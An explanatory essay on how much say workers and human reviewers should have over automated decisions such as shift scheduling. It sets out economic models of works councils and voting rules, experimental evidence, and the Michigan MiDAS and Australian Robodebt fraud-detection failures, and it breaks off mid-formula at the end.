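# Human voice in automated decisions, and when more of it costs more than it gives

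## What does it mean for people to have a say in an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that software makes, or recommends so strongly that the recommendation usually stands. Banks use such software to approve loans, and employment offices use it to choose which job seekers get training. Employers use it to assign, schedule, monitor, score or discipline workers, which is called algorithmic management. When an organisation adopts such a system, someone has to decide how much influence people keep over its output. That choice affects how many mistakes get through, how long decisions take and who bears the consequences of bad ones.

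### Who has the say

A chain of shops might use a scheduling program to draw up its weekly rotas. The program forecasts how busy each shop will be, checks who is available and assigns the shifts. One week it gives a sales assistant the closing shift on Tuesday and the opening shift on Wednesday. The shop manager may have the power to move one of them. Replacing the system's decision in this way is called an override. The assistant, who has to work the shifts, can ask for a swap or complain. Elected staff representatives can challenge the chain-wide rule that allows a late close before an early start. In Germany and several other countries, these representatives sit on a works council, which has legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes more.

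People often mistakenly group these people together as "human oversight". Worker voice means any channel through which workers can influence decisions about their work, from a complaint to a veto. A manager's override isn't worker voice, because it gives discretion (the freedom to decide by judgement rather than a fixed rule) to the manager, who may well use it to make the assistant's week worse.

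A person can also be involved in a decision without having any power over it. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems in their daily work, including two crew members at chain businesses who used scheduling software. For doctors, the software was an assistant that flagged an anomaly or suggested a diagnosis, while the doctor made the decision and was responsible for it. For bank staff, it was what the researchers call an arbiter. Underwriting software approved or refused the loan, and the banker had to explain the result to the customer. In scheduling, hiring and resource allocation, the software took the place of a manager, because it directed the work or everyone expected its recommendation to be followed.

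The banker is in an awkward position that Lee and colleagues call accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker remains answerable for an outcome after some or all of the authority over it has moved to the system. What people needed from the software depended on their position. Doctors needed help checking a recommendation, bankers needed reasons and alternatives they could pass on to a customer, and workers whom the software directed needed a way to inspect and contest its patterns over time. We cannot estimate how common each arrangement is from sixteen interviews, but they are enough to show that the people involved in automated decisions can have very different jobs.

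### When people can act, and how strongly

People can influence the rota before the chain installs the program, when the program issues a week's shifts, and afterwards. Each group's options depend on the stage.

| | Design of the system | The single decision | Appeal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop manager | Tests the program on past weeks | Moves a shift before the rota goes out | Reports repeated mistakes to head office |
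| Sales assistant | Explains which hours cannot move, and why | Asks for a swap | Complains about a shift at short notice |
| Elected representatives | Negotiate limits, such as a minimum rest between shifts | Seldom deal with one shift | Take up a pattern of complaints |

The strength of the say also varies. The weakest form is information, where staff learn that the program exists and which data it uses. Consultation requires the employer to hear workers or their representatives before deciding, but not to get their consent. An override changes the outcome of a case. A veto stops a decision but does not replace it with another. Codetermination goes further than consultation by giving workers' representatives a legal right to share in a decision, so the employer cannot make it without them or an arbitrator. The law requires some of these rights for some decisions, and firms grant others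 by choice.

A stronger right doesn't always give people more say, because a weak right early on can change more than a strong one later. If the chain listens to its staff while setting up the program and adds a rule of eleven hours' rest, every future rota is different, whereas an override on Tuesday night fixes only Wednesday morning. A right can also come too late to have any effect. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) complain that workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence on it. They want collective bargaining to cover both the introduction of such systems and their design.

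### In the loop and on the loop

A person who oversees single decisions can be in the loop or on the loop. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, so the rota sits in the shop manager's inbox until the manager approves it. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself and can step in, so the rota goes to everyone's phone at noon on Friday unless the manager stops it.

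If the overseer is "in the loop" and must approve each decision, people wait whenever the overseer is busy, tired or on holiday. If the overseer is "on the loop" and only steps in to correct decisions, those decisions still take effect during that time, including the mistaken ones. Many organisations therefore look for something in between, usually selective review, in which the system sends only some decisions to a person, typically the uncertain or high-stakes ones, and the rest take effect at once.

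Researchers do not always use the terms this strictly. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) note in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* that "human in the loop" commonly covers any automated process that requires human interaction, and that much of the research does not specify whether the person can change the result. Readers learn little from a claim that a system "has a human in the loop" unless they know whether that person can change the result.

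### How many firms use these systems

On 14 October 2026, the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized enterprises and mid-caps, which are the next size up. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of these companies already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. Most of those already using it describe their use as limited and experimental.

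The 42% includes companies that use AI for any purpose, and the most common purpose is unrelated to managing staff. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that, among the companies that use the tools, 47% use them for customer service and client relations, 36% for monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. This means about 15% of all the surveyed companies use AI for monitoring and about 13% for planning and scheduling.

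In the survey, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions. Among firms that use AI, 61% get help from it in making decisions, according to *Close to two thirds of European SMEs already use or plan to* (2026). EUbusiness reports that only 2% of decisions are fully automated. The Brussels Times also gives 2% as a share of decisions, but its summary gives it as a share of companies. While 49% of companies do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about their workforce, 75% expect the same technologies to improve job quality.

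The 90% figure is little evidence of how much say anyone has. The survey's definition of algorithmic management includes tools that only recommend and leave the final decision to people. A shop manager who accepts every rota unread therefore counts as making the decision, as does one who rewrites half of it. The survey also covered companies, not their employees. Surveys of workers show a wider reach. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites a 2024 survey in which algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. (The similarity to the 42% of companies is a coincidence.) A different poll put the EU average at 51.3%, and EPRS warns that the surveys measure adoption inconsistently. EPRS agrees that most current systems assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions, but adds that they often make work more intense despite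 the oversight.

### What efficiency covers

Arguments about human involvement usually concern efficiency, by which people mean at least four things: the error rate, the delay before a decision takes effect, the labour cost of making and checking it, and the joint surplus, which is the total gain a firm and its workers produce together, before they divide it. A change can improve one of these and harm another.

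Suppose the scheduling program assigns 200 shifts a week in one shop and gets ten of them wrong. The manager spends a minute checking each shift and fixes six of the ten mistakes, which reduces the error rate from 5% to 2%. The check takes three hours and twenty minutes, or about 33 minutes for each mistake corrected. If the manager can only start on Friday afternoon, the staff learn their hours a day later. If the manager has four hours a week for the job, the check takes up 83% of them. This share of a reviewer's available time is called utilisation, and it matters a good deal when work arrives unevenly. Whether the check is efficient depends on how much harm a wrong shift does. Opening the shop without anyone who has the keys does more harm than losing half an hour of a manager's time, but having one cashier too many on a quiet morning probably doesn't.

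The joint surplus should be recorded separately from the firm's profit because profit can rise while the joint surplus falls. Suppose the program calls people in at short notice. This saves the shop €500 a week in idle time but costs the staff €700 a week in lost pay and childcare. The firm's accounts would show only the €500 gain, although the firm and its workers together are €200 a week worse off.

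There is some evidence that algorithmic management improves some of these measures while worsening others. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, a report by the EU agency that studies working conditions, acknowledges that the technology can make firms more efficient and better at managing risk, but also cites a growing body of research linking it to more intense work, more time pressure and less autonomy. Most of those studies are qualitative, so they are better evidence of how the harm occurs than of how large it is. The effects also seem to depend on the job, with workers coping better when they have more autonomy, support from the organisation and opportunities to use their skills. The European Commission (2025) reached similar conclusions from a survey of 70,000 workers, 37% of whom reported that their employer monitors their working hours digitally. It found efficiency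 gains alongside a risk of more stress and less autonomy, particularly in sectors such as transport and mining.

### The case for more say and the case for less

The argument for giving people a larger say starts with the fact that they know things the software doesn't. A sales assistant knows that the Tuesday delivery needs two people who can lift, and that a colleague listed as "available" is free only after the school run. This is soft information, knowledge that people have and use but that is not recorded in the data. If staff have no way to pass it on, the program repeats the same mistake every week in every shop. The people who live with the mistakes also have the best reason to report them, and they need some protection when the system works as intended but against their interests. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable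 targets or unfair schedules. The European Trade Union Confederation's *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive* goes further and asserts that AI has a positive effect when employers introduce it through collective bargaining.

The public largely supports human involvement. In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), conducted in April and May 2024, 77% of Europeans favoured involving workers and their representatives in the design and adoption of new technologies, and 74% favoured a ban on fully automated decisions. This is good evidence of what people want, but no evidence that involving them leads to better decisions.

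The argument for giving people less say starts with the drawbacks of each intervention. People have to be paid to check decisions, and waiting for a check delays good decisions as well as bad ones. The person who steps in may be wrong more often than the program. Two managers may treat the same request differently. A group with a veto can block a change that would benefit nearly everyone until the group gets something in return.

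Tschiatschek and colleagues add a less obvious point, about who ends up setting the policy. Their example is an employment office. A "strategic decision-maker", such as a government or the head of the agency, picks an algorithm that predicts each job seeker's chances and recommends whether to pay for training. A "practical decision-maker", the caseworker, then decides each case. The strategic decision-maker wants the algorithm *A* that gives the highest value of

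F(*A*) = g(*A*) + w₁ρ₁(*A*) + w₂ρ₂(*A*) + …

where g is the main objective, say lower unemployment, each ρ is a social statistic such as the change in women's unemployment, and each w is the weight that statistic gets. If the caseworkers may change any recommendation they like, the agency has no control over the F it ends up with. Capping the share of cases that they may change does not fully solve the problem, because the agency can still pick the wrong algorithm if it ignores what the caseworkers will do. Imagine that one algorithm scores 100 when caseworkers follow it and 80 after the worst changes the cap permits, while another scores 95 and 90. An agency that forgets about its caseworkers picks the first. One that guards against the worst case picks the second.

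The model shows that this can happen, but it takes the goals of the person at the top as given. A caseworker who departs from those goals may be acting on prejudice or on a fact about the job seeker that the algorithm never received, and the model allows for both. It also shows that adding a human overseer changes whose aims the system serves, though not necessarily for the better.

Employers' organisations have a different objection. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025) called on the Parliament to reject proposed new rules on algorithmic management, on the ground that the EU already has a comprehensive legal framework for AI in employment. An employer can hold that view and still consult staff about every new program, so the statement is not evidence that consultation slows firms down.

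Much of the disagreement is about facts that vary from one decision to another: how often the person knows something the software does not, whether that person acts on that knowledge or on something worse, and how much harm an hour's delay does. The answers can differ within a single firm. The chain of shops might gain a great deal from one conversation with its staff about rest periods but lose money by requiring a manager to sign off on every swapped shift. Economists describe roughly this pattern with an inverted U, in which the joint surplus first rises with the amount of say and then falls.

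## Why would more human say first help and then hurt?

One source of the inverted U is a model of works councils in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (Freeman and Lazear, 1995). Freeman and Lazear wanted to explain why most Western European countries require councils by law. Most of the managers Freeman and a colleague had interviewed thought councils were valuable, and if a council makes a firm and its workers jointly better off, the firm should set one up without a law.

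They argue that a council's power affects both the size of the joint surplus and how the two sides divide it. They compare the surplus to a pie. A quarter of a 12-inch pie is about 28 square inches, while an eighth of a 16-inch pie is only about 25. A firm may therefore reject a council that would increase the surplus but leave the firm with less.

### What the firm would choose and what workers would choose

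Let x be the council's power, from none (x = 0) to the most it could have (x = 1). In the chain of shops, x is low if the council may only read the scheduling program's rules, and high if no rule can change without its consent. Freeman and Lazear assume that the joint surplus, R(x), rises at first because decisions improve, peaks at x*, and then falls because management no longer has enough control. The workers' share of the surplus, t(x), rises throughout because more power strengthens their bargaining position.

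The firm keeps (1 − t)R. It does best at the x where

(1 − t)R′ = t′R

with the prime marking how fast each quantity changes as x increases. The left side is the firm's part of the extra surplus, and the right side is what it loses because the workers' share has grown. The right side is positive, so R′ must be positive too. The joint surplus is therefore still rising at the firm's favourite point, which means the firm stops short of x*. Workers receive tR, and the same reasoning takes them past x*, to a point where they accept a smaller total for a larger share of it.

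In an invented example, let R = 100 + 40x − 40x² and t = 0.2 + 0.2x.

| | Council's power, x | Joint surplus | Firm gets | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No council | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Firm's choice | about 0.16 | 105.3 | 80.9 | 24.4 |
| Joint optimum | 0.5 | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Workers' choice | 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The firm earns only 0.9 more with the council it likes best than with no council, so a small fixed cost is enough to stop it from creating one. Someone must run elections, and councillors spend hours in meetings instead of at work. Suppose this costs 1.5, which comes out of the surplus before the two sides divide it. The firm can then get at most 79.8 with a council and 80 without one, so it creates none. Yet at x = 0.5 the surplus would be 108.5 after the cost, compared with 100 without a council. With these numbers, any fixed cost above about 1.2 stops the firm, although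 a council would raise the total surplus as long as it cost less than 10.

A government that knew R(x) could require x*. Freeman and Lazear suggest that a government without this knowledge can still use the fact that x* lies between the firm's choice and the workers' choice. The midpoint of those choices is about 0.58, where the joint surplus is 109.7. This is close to the maximum because of the numbers in the example, and the model implies only that x* is somewhere between the two choices.

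The model can also help explain why most American firms gave up the councils they created in the 1920s. At their peak, these councils covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and public utilities. Firms consulted them but did not show them their financial records. Workers complained that the councils had no real power, some managers complained that workers did not cooperate, and most firms dropped the councils in the following decade. This fits the prediction that firms grant too little power, but a worsening economy and a new law that made it easier to form proper unions may also have contributed.

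### Why the two sides do not simply make a deal

An obvious objection to this result is that workers could pay the firm to accept the stronger council. Moving from the firm's choice to the joint optimum, the firm loses 3.9 and workers gain 8.6, so a payment of 6 would leave both better off. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain freely will reach such a deal and maximize their joint surplus.

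Freeman and Lazear acknowledge in a footnote that their result contradicts the theorem. They explain that they gave the two sides only one tool, x, for both producing the surplus and dividing it, but they don't defend that assumption there. Jirjahn and Smith (2017), in *Nonunion Employee Representation*, defend it by explaining why the payment would be hard to arrange.

Workers rarely have the money to pay in advance, and lenders may refuse them. Workers would then have to pay later by giving up part of a pay rise, but in a bad year there may be no rise to give up. Some of the gain, such as a predictable rota for a sales assistant, isn't money and can't be used to pay the employer. The employer also has little reason to believe a promise to accept a smaller rise, because once the council has its power, nothing stops it from pushing for the full one. The two sides would also negotiate with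 unequal information, which is one of the problems the council is supposed to solve.

These obstacles weaken an argument that Jirjahn and Smith trace to Jensen and Meckling, two economists who opposed mandatory codetermination. In their view, competition would force firms to adopt worker representation if it were efficient, so its absence shows that it is inefficient. But if the two sides can't make the deal, the absence of a council doesn't show whether one would have raised the firm's joint surplus or lowered it.

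Another solution is to settle the division of the surplus outside the firm. If workers in the example received 25% of the surplus whatever the council's power, the firm would keep 75% of R, so it would choose x = 0.5, which makes R largest. Freeman and Lazear think this helps explain why councils exist mainly in countries where unions and employers' federations set most pay for a whole industry. In practice, the solution works only partly. Interviewees in Germany described councils that gave up their say over holiday timing in exchange for pay or benefits above the industry agreement.

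### Why the surplus rises at first

A council can make bad news believable. Suppose only management knows whether a firm is doing well or in trouble, and a firm in trouble will close unless everyone works faster. Workers would rather speed up than lose their jobs, but they doubt management's warnings because they know it would like them to work faster in good times too. Say that a normal pace is worth 10 to a worker, a fast pace 7, and leaving the firm 2 (these numbers are also invented). Workers who cannot tell good times from bad do better to insist on a normal pace if the chance of good times is above (7 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 62.5%. If that chance is 80%, they insist, and the firm closes in the other 20% of cases. A council that can inspect the accounts prevents these closures.

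Firms won't always open their accounts to workers voluntarily, because workers would also see when there is no need to hurry. This fits the interviews, in which several managers praised councils for getting bad news across, but none praised them for keeping workers informed in good times.

The firm also needs information from workers, who often have good reason to keep it to themselves. Freeman and Lazear use the example of a firm that asks its workers how much pay they would give up for a benefit. Those who love the benefit pretend to care less about it, since an honest answer would cost them more pay. Similarly, a sales assistant who tells the scheduling program that they can work Sundays may end up working every Sunday. Jirjahn and Smith describe a related problem with performance pay, which economists call the ratchet effect. Workers hold back because they expect the employer to raise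 the target once they have shown what they can do. It is safer for workers to be honest if they have some control over how the firm uses the information.

Employees could speak up individually, without a council, but Jirjahn and Smith point out that whoever complains bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the improvement. Employees also don't know how many colleagues agree with them. Some just leave, and the employer can tell from a resignation that something is wrong but not what to change.

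Finally, the two sides may find a solution that neither had alone. In one large company, management told the works council how much money it had to save to keep an engineering facility open, and left the plan to the workers. Some schemes that management had thought impossible turned out to work. This is a single case from an interview, so it illustrates how a council can help but not how often one does.

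### Why it falls later

The simplest reason for the fall is that management loses control over decisions it needs to make. Freeman and Lazear state this without modelling it. Jirjahn and Smith describe one way power can reduce the surplus as well as redistribute it. Representatives whose consent the firm needs on one matter can withhold it to win concessions on another. A hostile employer may spend money to isolate the representatives, who then spend their time fighting back. Both sides use up resources competing for shares of the surplus.

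Delay is the drawback that the managers in the interviews mentioned most, and Freeman and Lazear model it with a comparison to American football. A team has 30 seconds left and needs a touchdown. The players have time for one attempt if they stop to confer and two if they don't. Suppose that conferring gives the single attempt a 50% chance of success. Without it, each attempt has a smaller chance p, and the chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)². If p is 29%, this comes to 49.6%, so conferring is slightly better. If p is 30%, it comes to 51%, so the players should not confer. If conferring means losing two attempts instead of one, it is better only when p is below about 21%.

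Consultation also wastes time unless one side knows something relevant to the decision that the other doesn't. Freeman and Lazear therefore expect it to be most valuable where workers and managers have very different experience of the job. It seems likely to be useful, for example, when head office staff who have never worked a closing shift run a program that sets rotas from sales data.

Further opinions also become less valuable as they come in. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026), a mathematical study of when a group should stop collecting votes, starts from the idea that waiting is useful only because the leading side might still lose. As votes accumulate, a reversal becomes exponentially less likely, while each period of delay adds the same loss. Past some point, the expected improvement in the decision from another round of votes is smaller than the loss from waiting for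 it.

### How many people should have to agree

An older theory produces a similar curve, based on how many members of a group must agree before the group acts. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock published it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which side they will be on in future decisions.

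This person faces two costs. External costs are the harm that other people's decisions do to them. These are highest when any one member can act for everyone. In a town where any resident could order road repairs at public expense, each would have their own street repaired and the town would spend too much on roads. External costs fall as more people must agree, and they reach zero when everyone must, because each person can then veto whatever would hurt them. Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement, and these rise with the number who must agree.

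Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why decision costs rise especially fast near unanimity. If six people out of ten must agree, they can replace anyone who demands too much, but if all ten must agree, nobody is replaceable and each can demand most of the gain in return for consent. Some towns let any 20% of nearby owners block an exception to land-use rules, so a developer needs the consent of just over 80%. That is much easier to get than 100%, because a stubborn owner who refuses compensation may not get enough neighbours to join the protest.

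Dictatorship would have the lowest decision costs. The best voting rule minimises the sum of decision costs and expected harm, so it depends on how much harm a bad decision can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten staff representatives vote on rules for the scheduling program, and q is the share who must agree. Let the cost of reaching agreement be 20q⁴ and the expected harm be H(1 − q)². H is 10 for a rule about which day the rota comes out, and 100 for a rule that would let the program cut people's contracted hours.

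| Representatives who must agree | Cost of agreement | Total cost: day of the rota | Total cost: cuts to contracted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 81.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 26.3 |
| 8 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Five votes are best for the day of the rota and eight for the cuts. Buchanan and Tullock draw the same distinction between ordinary public business and decisions that change people's established rights. For decisions about rights, they think people might refuse to let the group decide at all unless they had something close to a veto. They treat a simple majority as just one of many points on the curve.

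The theory suits a vote among colleagues better than a dispute between staff and management. It assumes that people do not know which side they will be on, and Buchanan and Tullock accept that it fails where a dominant group can expect to stay dominant. A shop manager and a sales assistant both know which of them will work the late shift, and each would choose a rule with that in mind, so the problem is again the one Freeman and Lazear describe.

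### Testing the trade-off in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested whether a veto makes agreement harder. They put 48 Oxford students into groups of three to divide £20, which shrank by 10% each time a proposal failed. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap arises because three people are less likely to agree than two, but students were also more likely to reject low offers under unanimity. When offered roughly the smallest share that theory predicts they should accept, they refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule.

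The veto did protect students from being left out. Under majority rule, more than three quarters of the proposals in the last ten periods gave one student nothing, whereas under unanimity almost every proposal gave each student at least 30%. Whether this protection is worth the delay depends on how people feel about risk. The other two students gain what the excluded student loses, so someone with an equal chance of being in any of the three positions loses nothing on average from the exclusions. Majority rule is therefore better for anyone who doesn't mind the gamble, because it involves less delay. People who couldn't risk being left out would accept some delay in exchange for a veto.

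In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) then compared groups of three with groups of seven. They found that first proposals failed more often in the larger groups, and also more often under unanimity. This supports another of Buchanan and Tullock's conjectures, that a rule that works in a small committee may be too slow for a large one.

In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rule. Seventeen groups of five had to agree on a point on a grid, and each member lost more money the farther the group's point was from their own. Collecting each vote also cost the group money. Before each of nine rounds, the members voted on how many of them would have to agree. On average, they wanted to require 2.18 votes when distance cost little and votes cost a lot, and 3.66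 when distance cost a lot and votes cost little.

The results are in the direction Buchanan and Tullock would predict, but the stakes had much less effect when agreement was expensive. Making distance five times as costly raised the average from 2.18 to 2.31 at $2 a vote, and from 2.78 to 3.66 at 50 cents a vote. No group chose unanimity in any round. The experimenters set both costs themselves, so the results show how people respond to a trade-off they can see, but not how large either cost is in a real organisation.

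### What if the curve has a different shape?

Whether there is a single best point in the middle depends on the shape of the curves. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) shows that Buchanan and Tullock get one by assuming that the total cost is convex, or bowl-shaped. Harm might instead stay high until nearly everyone must agree, as Buchanan and Tullock expect when rights are at stake. Persuasion might also get easier as more people agree.

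A small change to the example of the ten representatives can change which rule is best. If the cost of agreement stays at 20q⁴ but the harm becomes H(1 − q⁴), which stays high for longer, the total is H + (20 − H)q⁴. When H is 100, the total falls all the way to unanimity, so everyone should have a veto. When H is 10, the total is lowest when nobody's agreement is needed. When H is 20, the total is 20 under every rule, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one. Nguyen concludes that people then need some other standard, or a second round of bargaining, to settle on a rule. The argument is purely theoretical and shows that these cases are possible, but not that they are common.

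A moderate amount of say can even be worse than either a little or a lot. *No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) models an election in which voting takes effort. The option that most people prefer always wins if voting takes almost no effort or a great deal, but it can lose if voting takes a moderate amount. Elections differ from firms, but something similar could happen with a works council. A council with enough power to hold up a new scheduling rule, but not enough to improve it, might do worse than either a purely advisory council or one that shares the decision. R(x) would then have two peaks, and a firm that increased x a little and saw the surplus fall would be wrong to conclude that it had gone too far.

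Few measurements exist that could settle this. Freeman and Lazear assumed the shape of R(x) and knew of no statistical study showing that the information that councils pass on raises the joint surplus. Their closest evidence was a Japanese study in which firms with more effective consultation committees were more profitable, but profit is only part of R. With automated decisions, x is hard to measure as well. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on work with AI, found no validated measure of how a firm divides decision authority between people and AI systems.

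Existing works councils and worker directors provide little evidence about what happens when workers have a lot of say. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, found no effect of codetermination reforms on aggregate economic outcomes, and one of their explanations is that the existing laws give workers little authority. If so, most of the available evidence covers only low levels of say, and researchers have had few chances to see whether, or at what point, more say starts to hurt.

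## What happens when people have no real say?

Few organisations have tried giving workers a great deal of say, but some governments have tried giving people almost none. Michigan and Australia both used software to accuse people of taking too much in benefits, with few or no staff checks before the accusations went out. The accused were claimants, not employees, but they were in much the same position as a sales assistant whose shifts are assigned by a program, because they knew facts about their own case that the software lacked and had to live with the result.

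### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a state department said the system could run without human intervention.

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked. The program compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen to deal with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used the mail had 14. If a claimant didn't answer, the program recorded that they had deliberately deceived the agency.

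Answering didn't always help. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed chains of rules that the agency had written, and some multiple-choice options led straight to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant added that the mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, but the program had no way to detect it. The form also didn't warn people that silence would count as fraud, although a consultant had advised the agency to make this clear.

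The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS billed the claimant for the overpayment, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and arranged to seize tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account. The agency charged her $7,095 for the benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

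Some accusations came from a practice called income spreading. If the agency knew only what someone had earned over a quarter, it divided the total evenly across the weeks. The agency's records show another claimant, Khadija Cole, earning exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. MiDAS calculated an overpayment of $362 for each week, or $4,706 in all.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 a federal judge stopped the state from collecting on the old findings until staff had reviewed each one, and the governor signed a law against finding fraud without human involvement. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes a $20 million settlement to compensate about 3,000 people, who had waited nearly nine years for it.

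### How often the findings were wrong

Reports on MiDAS often say that 93% of the findings the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff took part. FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (2017) printed both figures, which are genuine but come from different stages of the state's review.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% figure in December 2016. According to Bridge Michigan, it was based on the agency's review of 22,427 of 53,633 computer-made findings, of which the agency confirmed only 1,462 (6.5%) as fraud. The other figure was still changing when FOX 17 printed it in May 2017, and the agency's own release that day gave it as 47.5%. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final results for both groups that August.

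| Published | Software alone: cases reviewed | Reversed | Staff took part: cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% | | |
| May 2017 | | | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% | 22,589 | 44% |

It is therefore fairer to compare 85% with 44%. The state reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) put the refunds at $20.8 million. These totals leave out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through an appeal.

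A reversal meant the state withdrew the accusation of fraud, not that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The Talent Investment Agency explained that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to cheat.

Staff involvement also can't account for the whole gap of 41 percentage points. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency had been in contact with the claimant in the staff cases, whereas many automatic findings rested on an unanswered questionnaire. The cases that went to an investigator may have differed in other ways too, since they weren't assigned at random.

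The agency's May release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why findings with staff involvement were still so often wrong. Of the 6,872 reversals it reports up to that point, 72% came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without those cases, the agency reversed about 1,920 of the remaining 9,500, or 20%. A large part of the staff's error rate came from this rule, and would have remained however carefully they applied it.

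### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia used the same kind of averaging on a larger scale. People on benefits there report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's records usually covered a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government's software divided the earnings in those records evenly between fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

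In an invented example, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and draws a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100 a fortnight. This person had no earnings while on the benefit and owes nothing. But the software averages the tax office's total of A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. That income would have reduced the benefit by A$450 a fortnight, so the software calculates a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights.

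| | Worked half the year, then claimed | Worked all year and hid it while claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| True earnings in each fortnight on the benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Averaged earnings in each fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt according to the software | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging cannot distinguish between these two people because their totals for the year are the same. The errors also don't cancel out over the year. Averaging understates the first person's income in the months when they had a job, but they weren't claiming then, so the government owes them nothing for those months.

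Whoever claims a debt normally has to show that it exists, but Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Before the scheme, staff who found a mismatch could ask the employer for records before they raised a debt. Under Robodebt, a letter told recipients to confirm or correct the figures themselves, and the software used the average if they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence. A payslip would settle the matter, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from five years earlier.

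By Christmas 2016, the Australian government was sending out more than 20,000 Robodebt notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Prime Minister Albanese repeated those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the commission reported. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) adds that the commission criticised several officials, including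 former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had not properly investigated the averaging as the responsible minister.

The evidence the commission uncovered also reopened the question of compensation. Most recipients who had paid got their money back in late 2020. In September 2022, under a first class action settlement, the government paid them a sum similar to the interest they had lost (Services Australia, *Robodebt class action settlement*). Lawyers appealed after the commission's report, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each, and that the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

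According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm handling the payments expected to make the fixed ones between October 2026 and March 2027, with individually assessed claims to follow. In September, parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX), which protects the payments from some of the usual deductions. The Department of Social Services promised a separate income tax exemption by mid-2027 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). The company that financed the lawsuit is still in dispute over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

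### How one mistake spreads

The number of wrong decisions that a bad rule produces is roughly

*n* × *e* × *T*

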